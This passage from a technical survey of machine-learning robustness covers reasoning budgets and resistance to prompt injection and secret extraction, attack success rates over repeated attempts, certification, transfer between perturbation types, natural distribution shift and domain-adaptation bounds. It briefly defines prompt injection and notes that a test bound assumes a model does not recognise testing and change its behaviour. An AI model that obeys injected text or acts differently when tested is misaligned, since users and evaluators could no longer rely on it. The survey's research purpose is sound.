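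*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) tested open reasoning models and found a similar split. With a larger reasoning budget, models generally got better at keeping a secret that an attacker tried to extract and at resisting prompt injection, where an attacker puts text in a document or web page to replace the user's instructions. Their resistance to harmful requests did not improve significantly.

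A plausible explanation is that the first two tasks have a clear rule to apply, such as following only the user's instructions, and more reasoning gives the model more chances to detect text that breaks it. Whether the model answers a borderline request depends more on what it was trained to refuse, which longer reasoning does not change. Faghih and colleagues found that reasoning also helped with harmless variation, making Qwen 3 models more accurate and more consistent across paraphrases, although many answers still changed.

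### How attempts change a success rate

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p=1\%$, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred. But a 1% average can also arise when one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, and then repeating a request doesn't raise the success rate above 1%. A test with one attempt per request cannot distinguish the two cases.

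The same caution applies to the robustness figures in system cards, the documents in which developers publish safety results for new models. A model that attackers break 5% of the time with one attempt is much less robust than one they break 5% of the time with a hundred. It also matters whether the attacker could learn from earlier failures, because such an attacker will usually do better than the formula predicts.

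### What can be certified

Exact verification doesn't yet scale to full language models, so certificates have to treat the model as a black box. One method adapts randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The text version keeps a random subset of the words, for example ten out of 100, masks the rest, and classifies what remains. It repeats this many times and returns the most common class.

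If an attacker replaces $r$ of the words, a random sample of ten misses all of them with probability

$$\binom{100-r}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10}$$

For $r=3$ this is about 73%. The other 27% of samples contain at least one replaced word, and in the worst case the attacker controls the vote on all of them. With two classes, the result is safe if the original class has more than about 77% of the votes. At $r=7$, more than half of the samples contain a replaced word, so even a unanimous vote certifies no more than six replaced words.

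The classifier sees only a tenth of the text, which lowers its accuracy. The certificate also covers the wrong changes, since it includes replacing "not" with another word, which should change the answer, and excludes a full paraphrase. Covering inserted words would require a different calculation. Free-form answers may have no majority, because two good responses rarely match word for word. The vote can instead be on a simpler question, such as whether the model refused, but the certificate then covers only that question.

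*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) uses the steepness of a model's output to bound the difference between its log probabilities for the next token under two prompts with the same meaning. It approximates the model by a linear function and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The bound correlates strongly with measured prompt sensitivity, but it is far too high to guarantee a stable answer, a problem that also weakens such bounds for images. Because the bound ignores curvature, even a small value would not prove that the answer is stable.

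Sampling gives a usable guarantee for a stated distribution of prompts, such as randomly drawn questions that a fixed program rewords. The zero-failure bound applies to these prompts as it does to images. It does not cover questions that people phrase differently from the program, and it assumes the model does not recognise the test and change its behaviour.

The bound also does not cover an attacker, who searches for rare failures instead of drawing prompts at random. In a long conversation, each new prompt also depends on the model's previous answer, so changing the model changes the distribution of prompts it receives.

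## Does robustness to one kind of variation carry over to another?

Robustness often carries over to closely related kinds of variation, but seldom to less similar ones. An image classifier trained to withstand tiny changes to every pixel can fail when a few pixels change a lot. Training classifiers to withstand artificial changes of any kind has usually done little to improve their accuracy on new photographs.

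### From one distance measure to another

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*, trained copies of one small network on CIFAR-10 against different perturbation sets and attacked every copy in three ways. The $L_1$ distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so a radius of 12 lets an attacker change 12 colour values across their full range.

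| Trained against | Clean accuracy | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | $L_2$, 0.5 | $L_1$, 12 | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| $L_2$ | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| $L_1$ | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| All three | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |

Training against $L_\infty$ attacks gave considerable robustness to Euclidean attacks but almost none to $L_1$ attacks. The reason can be seen in a linear classifier with weights $w_i$, where changing the sign of a score $s$ takes an $L_\infty$ perturbation of size $|s|/\sum_i|w_i|$ or an $L_1$ perturbation of size $|s|/\max_i|w_i|$. The classifier can resist $L_\infty$ attacks by relying on a few strong features, which keeps the sum of its weights small, but an $L_1$ attacker can then concentrate the whole perturbation on those features.

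Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data no classifier can resist both $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ attacks. Their proof uses the kind of data described earlier, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The $L_\infty$ attacker shifts the mean of the weak features in class $+1$ inputs from $0.03$ to $-0.03$. The $L_1$ attacker, with a budget of 2, reverses the strong feature in class $-1$ inputs, which is usually $-1$.

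Both attackers produce the same distribution of inputs, in which the strong feature is usually $+1$ and the weak features have mean $-0.03$. But the correct labels are opposite, so any output that is correct for one attacker is wrong for the other, and a classifier's two error rates must add up to at least 100%. This is no better than always outputting $+1$. Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to $L_\infty$ attacks conflicts almost as strongly with robustness to small rotations or shifts. A rotation or shift can move the strong feature to a position the classifier does not use.

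The conflict is milder on real images. On CIFAR-10, a network that Tramèr and Boneh trained against $L_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy under that attack, but only 8.7% when the attacker could choose either that attack or a rotation of up to 30 degrees combined with a shift of up to 3 pixels. Training on both kinds of attack raised this to 65.7%. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker combined a smaller rotation with a weaker $L_\infty$ perturbation, so robustness to each kind separately did not fully carry over to mixtures of the two.

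Gradient masking can make robustness seem to transfer better than it does. On MNIST, where most pixels are black, networks trained against $L_\infty$ attacks learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. An $L_1$ or $L_2$ attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so the attacker can't find these changes by following the gradient. A network trained against all three attacks seemed robust to all of them until Tramèr and Boneh used gradient-free attacks, which reduced its accuracy to 52%.

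A network that is robust to only one kind of attack may still have learned much that helps it resist others. Croce and Hein took a large network with 65.6% robust accuracy under $L_\infty$ attacks and 8.1% under $L_1$ attacks, and trained it for three more epochs on both. Its accuracy under the worst of three attacks ($L_\infty$, $L_1$ and $L_2$) rose to 51.2%, although its $L_\infty$ accuracy fell to 54.3%. Similar fine-tuning gave poor results on a network that had not already been trained for robustness.

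This training leaves out Euclidean attacks because a linear classifier that resists the $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ attacks at the radii in the table also resists every Euclidean perturbation up to about 0.62. The rule seems to hold roughly for deep networks too, although they are not linear. A small network trained from scratch on only $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ attacks reached 66.4% under Euclidean attacks, close to the 68.7% from training on Euclidean attacks directly.

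### Perturbations left out of training

A defender may not know which perturbations to expect. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested for this with six attacks that they kept out of training: $L_1$ changes, elastic warping, changes to JPEG-compressed images, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise, each optimised to cause errors. For each attack $A$, they scored a model by its accuracy at six perturbation sizes, relative to the best accuracy that adversarial training against that same attack had achieved:

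$$100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^6\text{accuracy}(A,\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^6\text{best accuracy}(A,\epsilon_k)}$$

The networks were trained on 100 ImageNet classes against $L_\infty$ perturbations of increasing size. The last column gives the average score over the six unforeseen attacks.

| $L_\infty$ radius in training | Clean accuracy | $L_\infty$ score | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
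| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against $L_\infty$ perturbations of up to 4/255 also improved robustness to the other kinds on average. Beyond 8/255, the network specialised in $L_\infty$ perturbations. Raising the training limit from 4/255 to 16/255 increased its $L_\infty$ score by 17 points but lowered its score on six unforeseen attacks by almost 5. Choosing a network by its $L_\infty$ score alone would therefore have favoured the wrong one for an unknown attacker. Training against Euclidean perturbations achieved a higher top score on the six attacks, 50.7.

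A companion paper, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), found that training against strong elastic warping lowered accuracy under every other attack it tested. The paper also explains why a test needs a range of perturbation sizes. If a test uses only weak settings for one attack and only strong settings for another, robustness will seem to carry over to the first attack but not the second, whatever the network has learned.

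An average can also hide losses on particular attacks. In Croce and Hein's experiments with a larger CIFAR-10 network, $L_\infty$ training raised accuracy under elastic warping from 0.2% to 59.4% and under adversarial snow from 3.9% to 35.9%. But accuracy under adversarial fog fell from 47.3% to 36.0%. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of that loss, because accuracy under fog also fell as a share of clean accuracy, from 50% to 44%. When the attacker could use the most damaging of eight unfamiliar attacks on each image, the network's accuracy was only 2.0%. Training on all three distance measures raised this to 15.3%.

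*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examined how design choices affect this transfer. The study covered 40 pre-trained networks, fine-tuned on six small datasets with two losses and three fine-tuning methods, always against $L_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255. The networks were then tested on $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks and on ordinary corruptions such as blur and snow. Convolutional networks pre-trained on large labelled datasets often did best. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found that transformers resisted attacks better when trained from scratch without adversarial examples.

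This study chose training settings separately for each configuration, which makes the comparison fairer. But its ranking depended on how much computation fine-tuning used. Networks with adversarial pre-training did best when computation was limited, while those with ordinary supervised pre-training did best with a full 50 epochs. The networks had at most 90 million weights, so the ranking may not hold for much larger ones.

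### Why a small ball misses rotation, fog and a new camera

A ball contains small changes to an image in every direction, but most natural changes are large and lie in a few particular directions. A CIFAR-10 image, for example, has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1. A new camera with a different exposure could easily brighten the image by a tenth of that range. This would move every value by 25.5/255, over three times the usual $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255. The Euclidean distance would be $0.1\sqrt{3072}\approx5.5$, eleven times the usual radius of 0.5.

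Fog blends each pixel with white or grey. At 30% white, a dark value of 0.2 becomes 0.44, a change of about 61/255. Small movements can change pixel values even more. If a white area meets a black one along a vertical edge running the full height of a 32-pixel-high picture, shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes 32 pixels, or 96 colour values, from one extreme to the other. The Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{96}\approx9.8$ and the $L_\infty$ distance is 1, the largest possible. Rotating the picture slightly changes pixels along the edges within it in the same way.

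A larger ball would not solve the problem, because it would also contain images that should get different labels. An $L_\infty$ ball of radius 1 around an image contains every other image. In Euclidean distance, a picture whose values typically differ from a uniform grey by 0.25 is only about 13.9 from that blank grey image. A Euclidean ball of radius 14 around the picture covers all the changes above, but a network that was stable across it would have to give the picture and the blank image the same label.

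A certificate loses most of its guarantee even when only the distance measure changes. The largest Euclidean ball inside an $L_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 also has a radius of 8/255, or 0.031, which is a sixteenth of the usual Euclidean radius of 0.5. In the experiments of *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019), certifying an $L_\infty$ ball likewise gave no useful guarantee against Euclidean perturbations.

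*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that a network's robustness within a ball around an image does indicate something about its robustness to random noise. In thousands of dimensions, such noise rarely moves an image far in the one direction that leads to the decision boundary. For rotation or fog, a tester can instead define the perturbation set by the angle or the fog's density and search over those few parameters. A tester can't do this for a camera that nobody has built yet, because the parameters to search aren't known.

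### Effective robustness

For natural changes of this kind, researchers usually compare accuracy on an ordinary test set with accuracy on a second set of real images. This comparison needs care because better models tend to do better on both. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, correct for this with effective robustness:

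$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the ordinary test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy under the shift, and $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy expected from a model with the same $\mathrm{acc}_1$ trained without any special robustness method. $\beta$ comes from a line fitted to the results of many such models, with accuracies converted to log-odds.

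In their example, model A's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under the shift, and model B's falls from 90% to 76%. To complete the calculation, suppose that the shift halves an ordinary model's odds of being right. At 80% accuracy, the odds fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, so $\beta(0.8)$ is 66.7%. At 90%, they fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, so $\beta(0.9)$ is 81.8%. Effective robustness is then $+8.3$ points for model A and $-5.8$ points for model B, although model B is more accurate on both test sets.

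Model B is still the better choice if the shifted test resembles the intended use. Effective robustness shows whether a training method does more than raise accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a method is applied to a given model.

### 204 models and 213 test conditions

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 that used a method meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on much more data. The 213 test conditions included artificial corruptions, attacks and seven natural shifts. Among the natural shifts were ImageNetV2, a new test set whose makers closely followed the original collection process, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied scenes.

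Robustness to artificial changes seldom carried over to these natural shifts. Across the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and for adversarial attacks the correlation was $-0.05$. Later work cited in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* found a stronger link when the artificial changes were more varied, so a low correlation for one average does not rule out that another set of tests could better predict robustness to natural shifts.

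Adversarial training did help with one closely related problem, in which neighbouring video frames look almost the same to people but can get different predictions from a model. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one such test. But for the ResNet-50 models, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the hardest frames by 8.5 points on average. There were also exceptions among the other shifts, such as one adversarially trained model that did 5.7 points better than its ordinary counterpart on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes.

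Only larger and more diverse training data helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and models trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. Dataset size alone did not ensure a gain, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored $-0.23$. All of these results are for models from 2020 or earlier.

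### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness is useful because ordinary models follow a regular pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted their accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on ordinary data. They transformed both axes with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. On many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version, the line explained 99.7% of the variation. On satellite photographs from later years, it explained 98.4%.

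Nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods fell on the same line as deep networks. Changing a network's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) also found that accuracy on ordinary test data strongly predicted accuracy on shifted data across many tasks. *Models Out of Line* (2022) describes models that leave the line as exceedingly rare.

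A simple model of the data suggests where the line comes from. Suppose each class is a Gaussian cloud with mean $y\mu$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $w$ then has accuracy

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|w\|}\right)$$

If a shift doubles $\sigma$, the number inside the brackets halves for every classifier, so all classifiers lie on one line on the transformed axes. An accuracy of 97.7% falls to 84.1%, and one of 84.1% falls to 69.1%. But if the noise grows in only one direction, classifiers that rely on that direction lose more accuracy than the others, and two classifiers with the same ordinary accuracy can have very different accuracies under the shift. Miller and colleagues use a Gaussian model of this kind to explain why CIFAR-10 models did not follow a line when tested on images with added Gaussian noise.

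The clearest exception was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on hospitals seen in training ranged from about 50% to 95% at a new one. The task has two classes, so the worst models did no better than guessing. Neither averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs nor pre-training on ImageNet removed this spread, but strong data augmentation reduced it.

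Models that score higher on the ordinary test can also do worse under new conditions. Suppose that the appearance of a tumour gives the right answer 90% of the time at every hospital, while the colour of the stain gives it 95% of the time at the training hospitals and 40% elsewhere. Models that rely more on the stain will then score higher on the ordinary test and lower at a new hospital, so it would be a mistake to choose a model for a new hospital by its test score.

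The line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on ImageNet-A bends for a different reason, which has more to do with how the images were chosen than with the models. ImageNet-A's makers kept only images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 did hardly better than chance on it, while above that level each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A.

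### Why did CLIP do better?

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was one of the models that did better under natural shifts than its ordinary accuracy predicted. It learned to match images with their captions instead of sorting images into fixed classes. One explanation is that a model learns more general concepts from language. Another is that CLIP's training images were more diverse. It's also possible that the training data contained many images like those in the tests, so that a test made of sketches, say, was hardly a shift for CLIP.

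Training one model on images with captions and another on the same images with class labels would isolate the effect of language. Retraining without test-like images, but with the same number of training images, would isolate the effect of those images. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that Fang and colleagues (2022) traced most of CLIP's robustness to the diversity of its training data.

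Two other results are evidence against language as the main cause. In Taori's study, the models trained on extra data gained some effective robustness without learning from captions. DINOv2, the most robust model in the tests by Zimmerli and colleagues, learned from images alone. Neither result shows whether diversity or overlap with the tests explains the robustness, because adding drawings to a training set, for example, makes it both more varied and more similar to a test set of drawings.

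The baseline is also a problem because researchers fitted $\beta$ to models trained on ImageNet, whose training images resemble the ImageNet test set but not the other test sets. CLIP's training images may resemble all of the test sets about equally. Similar accuracy on two test sets would then give CLIP a high effective robustness even if it did no better than other models on images unlike its own training data.

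More recent tests give little reason to expect adversarial training to make such models more robust to natural variation. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared CLIP with versions made robust to adversarial attack on image classification, segmentation and answering questions about images. Under natural variation, the robust versions did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. Zimmerli and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning of ResNet-50 networks helped with changes in structure but not in colour. So the gap between artificial and natural robustness that Taori's team measured in 2020 remains.

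### Same training, different random seed

Networks with the same design and training data can still differ in accuracy under a shift. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes an experiment with 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. The networks had practically the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, but their accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more on some sets of corrupted images.

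They call the cause underspecification. Many different networks fit the training data and pass the ordinary test equally well, and nothing in the training process favours those that also behave well under other conditions. Larger networks, pre-trained on 300 million images, showed a similar pattern when only the fine-tuning seed changed.

The medical results were similar. The performance of models that detect diabetic eye disease varied more on pictures from a new type of camera than on the ordinary test set. Models that recognise skin conditions had stable overall accuracy, but their accuracy for particular skin types depended on the seed.

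This can be true alongside accuracy on the line, because the line is fitted to models with a wide range of accuracies. If their shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points and the line explains 99% of the variance, individual models typically fall about 1.5 points from the line. That is as large as many of the gains on ImageNetV2 that Taori's team attributed to extra data, although the line explained more than 99% of the variance there. The seed experiment also used corruptions and a new camera, and accuracy under some corruptions does not follow the line.

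Variation between seeds makes it harder to tell whether width, architecture or a training method caused a difference in robustness. Suppose that accuracy on shifted data varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a researcher trains one wide network and one narrow one. Even if width has no effect, the two results will differ by more than 5 points about a quarter of the time. With ten runs of each, the averages would differ by that much only about once in 5,000 comparisons.

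More runs do not help if the two groups also differ in something else. A wide network with higher ordinary accuracy may be no more robust than that accuracy predicts, and a model trained on other data may have had images like the test images in its training set. A difference on one shift may also not hold on others. D'Amour and Heller found that, compared with networks that differed only in seed, a network could do well on one kind of corruption and poorly on another, so the best seed on blurred images may not be a good one for low contrast.

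## Can a robustness figure hold in an environment nobody has tested?

Test results alone cannot guarantee that a model will work in a new environment. Suppose a model reads scans well at every hospital that has tested it, but errs on a share $e$ of the scans at a hospital that has not. Now suppose the correct diagnosis for each scan at the new hospital were reversed, while everything at the tested hospitals stayed the same. The model would give the same answers, so it would err on a share $1-e$ of the new scans. In at least one of these two cases it is wrong at least half the time, and results from the tested hospitals cannot show which case is real.

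Any guarantee for the new hospital therefore depends on an assumption that links it to the old ones. The second world is far-fetched, but an assumption strong enough to rule it out may also rule out changes that really happen.

### Why a fixed labelling rule is not enough

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that this assumption is too weak to guarantee that a classifier fitted to the old inputs will work on the new ones, even if the two have nearly the same distribution. In a version of their example, 1,000 points lie in a row. The odd-numbered points come from the old environment and have label 0, and the even-numbered points come from the new environment and have label 1. The labelling rule never changes, and any stretch of the row contains almost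 the same share of the old points as of the new ones. But a classifier that outputs 1 below some threshold and 0 above it can fit the old points only by labelling them all 0, which makes it wrong on every new point.

No threshold does well in both environments, because its two error rates always add up to at least 100%. Even if some available classifier works in both, a learner may not find it when the inputs are very different, because two classifiers can agree on every old input and disagree on the new ones. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can overcome either problem without labelled examples from the new environment. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that similar inputs and a classifier that works in both environments are each necessary and together sufficient.

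A common remedy for covariate shift is to re-weight the training examples to match the new inputs. If snow appears in 1% of 10,000 training photographs and 50% of those in use, each snowy photograph gets a weight of 50 and each of the others about 0.5. The weighted set is only as informative as about 400 equally weighted photographs, because the 100 snowy ones carry half the weight. If no training photograph shows snow, there are no snowy photographs to re-weight. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also describe pairs of tasks that look identical in the training data, where re-weighting greatly improves the result on one task and makes it much worse on the other.

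Unlabelled examples from the new environment help in some settings. But in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner proved that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

### Assuming the new distribution is close

Another assumption limits how far the distribution can move. The Wasserstein distance $W(P,Q)$ between a tested distribution $P$ and a new one $Q$ is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn $P$ into $Q$. If the loss $\ell$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, moving one example by some distance changes its loss by at most $L$ times that distance. Averaging over all the moves gives

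$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+L\,r\qquad\text{whenever } W(P,Q)\le r$$

With an average loss of 0.10 in testing, $L=2$ and $r=0.05$, the loss in the new environment is at most 0.20.

The error count has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. It can be replaced with a ramp loss, which equals 1 for every wrong answer and falls steadily to 0 as the margin of a correct answer grows from 0 to 1. The average ramp loss is never below the error rate, so an upper bound on it also bounds the error rate.

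Distributionally robust optimisation can use all distributions within this radius as its ambiguity set and train the model to minimise its loss on the worst one. For logistic regression, if labels stay fixed and inputs can move anywhere, this worst-case loss is exactly the ordinary loss plus $r\|w\|$, where $w$ is the vector of weights. The method therefore penalises scores that change steeply with the inputs. If $r$ is large enough, the worst-case loss is lowest at $w=0$, which gives every patient the same probability of disease.

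So the bound depends on $r$, which nobody knows for an untested environment. Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the radius is typically small in this field, while natural shifts can be as large as the inputs. In the earlier example, the new camera makes every image brighter, which moves the distribution by about 5.5 in Euclidean distance. Even with $L=1$, the bound allows the ramp loss to rise by about 5.5, although this loss can never exceed 1.

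Data from the new environment would help to estimate $r$, but in $d$ dimensions the error of the usual estimate can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ samples. At that rate, halving the error with $d=20$ would take about a million times as many samples. The distance between the hospitals already tested is easier to study, but the next hospital may differ more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes the related point that a guarantee may require a threat model that natural shift does not imply.

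### Assuming the tasks are similar

The Wasserstein distance counts every change in the inputs, including changes that would not affect any classifier under consideration. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, counted only changes that could matter to a given class $\mathcal H$ of classifiers. Write $e_S(h)$ and $e_T(h)$ for the error rates of a classifier $h$ in the old and new environments. Their bound is

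$$e_T(h)\;\le\;e_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+e_{\text{joint}}$$

Two classifiers from the class may disagree more often in one environment than in the other. The distance $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is twice the largest such difference over all pairs. The last term is the sum of the error rates in the two environments for $h^*$, the single classifier that makes this sum smallest.

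The bound follows from three facts. In the new environment, $h$ can err only where $h^*$ errs or where the two disagree. They disagree there at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ more often than in the old environment. In the old environment, they can disagree only where at least one of them errs.

For the 1,000 points in a row, $e_S$ is 0 and half the distance is 0.002, but $e_{\text{joint}}$ is 1. The bound is therefore slightly above 100%, and the actual error rate is 100%.

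One can estimate the distance from unlabelled inputs, but the estimate is loose for large networks. Its error term depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of a million, bringing that term below 0.1 would take about 80 billion unlabelled inputs from each environment. Networks with a million weights can have an even higher VC dimension.

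The error rate of a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones can show that the bound is useless. If the classifier gets 10% of each wrong, half the distance is at least $1-0.1-0.1=0.8$, so the bound allows an error rate of 80% or more. The classifier could do this well just by recognising each hospital's scanner, even if the scanner has no effect on the diagnoses of the network being assessed.

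The term $e_{\text{joint}}$ is harder to estimate because doing so requires labels from the new environment. Users with enough of those labels could measure $e_T(h)$ directly. In practice, users assume that $e_{\text{joint}}$ is small, which means assuming that one classifier can do well in both environments.

Some methods try to shrink the distance by learning features whose distribution is the same in both environments. Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a counterexample in which a model with such features has low error in the old environment but still fails in the new one. In a simple case, old inputs are spread evenly between $-1$ and 0 and have label 1 above $-0.5$. New inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 1.5. The rule "label 1 between $-0.5$ and 1.5" is correct in both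 environments.

If the learned feature is instead $x+1$ for old inputs and $x-1$ for new ones, both environments fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so the distance is 0. But label 1 now lies above 0.5 in the old environment and below 0.5 in the new one, so a classifier that is perfect on the old data is always wrong on the new data. Matching the features raised $e_{\text{joint}}$ from 0 to 1, an increase that can't be detected from the unlabelled inputs.

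### Assuming that causes stay the same

Several training environments can give information that a single one cannot. In the earlier tumour example, suppose the colour of the stain gives the right diagnosis 95% of the time at one training hospital and 85% at another, while the tumour's appearance still gives it 90% of the time everywhere. The appearance has the same relation to the diagnosis at both hospitals, so it is a better candidate for use at a third. Formally, one looks for features $\Phi(x)$ such that

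$$P\big(y\mid\Phi(x),\,\text{environment}\big)$$

is the same in every environment. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen developed this idea as invariant prediction in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (2016). Their method tests sets of measured variables and keeps those that have a stable relation to the outcome. If the variables are the direct causes of the outcome, the relation also survives changes elsewhere in the system. It can still fail if the cause itself starts to work differently, as when a new variant of a virus changes the symptoms.

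In images, the causes are not separate variables but patterns of pixels, which a network has to find for itself. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). With $R_e(f)$ for the loss of the network's score $f$ in environment $e$, their practical objective is

$$\min_f\;\sum_e\left[R_e(f)+\mu\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

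The penalty, with weight $\mu$, is zero in an environment if slightly scaling the scores up or down would not reduce the loss there. A network that relies on the stain should be 95% confident at the first hospital and 85% confident at the second, so no single scale is best for both, and the penalty stays positive. A network that relies on the tumour's appearance should be 90% confident at both hospitals.

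"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method on coloured handwritten digits with two classes. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a classifier that used shape alone could reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Test accuracy was about 17% with ordinary training and about 67% with the invariant method.

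Two environments were enough because colour was the only unstable feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) shows that, in a linear model with $k$ dimensions of unstable features, the method needs more than $k$ environments. With $k$ or fewer, a model can use the unstable features, satisfy the method's condition in every training environment and even have a lower training loss than a model that ignores them. If hospital data had 100 unstable dimensions, the method would need data from at least 101 hospitals.

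*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared 14 training methods on seven standard image datasets, giving each method the same opportunity for tuning. None beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. The invariant methods may have had too few environments to work with, since each dataset has only three to six, but most real projects have no more than that.

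### Assuming that environments come from one population

A tester can avoid assumptions about causes and distances if the next hospital comes at random from the same population as the tested ones. Each hospital then counts as one trial, in which the model either meets some required accuracy or does not. This is the zero-failure calculation for a fixed distribution of inputs, with hospitals in place of inputs. If the model passes at all 30 hospitals in a random sample, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is

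$$1-0.05^{1/30}\approx9.5\%$$

If the model fails at one of the 30 hospitals, the limit rises to about 15%. Bringing the limit below 1% takes 299 hospitals without a failure.

The number of scans per hospital does not appear in this formula. More scans make the verdict on each hospital more reliable, but they do not increase the number of hospitals tested. The same limitation affects an estimate of average accuracy. Suppose two scans from the same hospital have a correlation of 0.05 in whether the model gets them right. Then 1,000 scans from each of 30 hospitals give about as much information as 590 independent scans, and adding more scans from those hospitals could not raise that figure above 600.

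Another guarantee comes from ranking hospitals, and it doesn't require setting a minimum accuracy. If 31 hospitals are chosen at random, each is equally likely to be the one where the model is least accurate. So before any testing, the chance that the model will do worse at the 31st than at any of the first 30 is at most 1 in 31, or about 3%.

The assumption that hospitals are chosen at random is weak, because those that volunteer for a trial often have better equipment and more staff than those that do not. Even a random sample of today's hospitals cannot show how a model will perform on a scanner that goes on sale next year.

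### Does over-parameterisation help under shift?

Hao and colleagues investigated whether widening a network makes it more robust in a new environment. They studied a random features model with $m$ hidden units and inputs with $p$ coordinates. Training chooses the smallest output weights that fit all $n$ noisy labels exactly. In the new environment, each input $x$ becomes $x+\delta$, where the shift $\delta$ is random and independent of $x$, but the true function stays the same.

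They assume conditions known as benign overfitting, under which a model can fit noise without harm on ordinary test data. Its excess error there, the part above the best possible error, goes to zero as $n$ grows. Under the shift it doesn't. With $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the label noise and $\tau$ for the strength of the shift, they prove that the excess error is at least a constant times

$$\sigma^2\tau\left(\frac pm+s\right)$$

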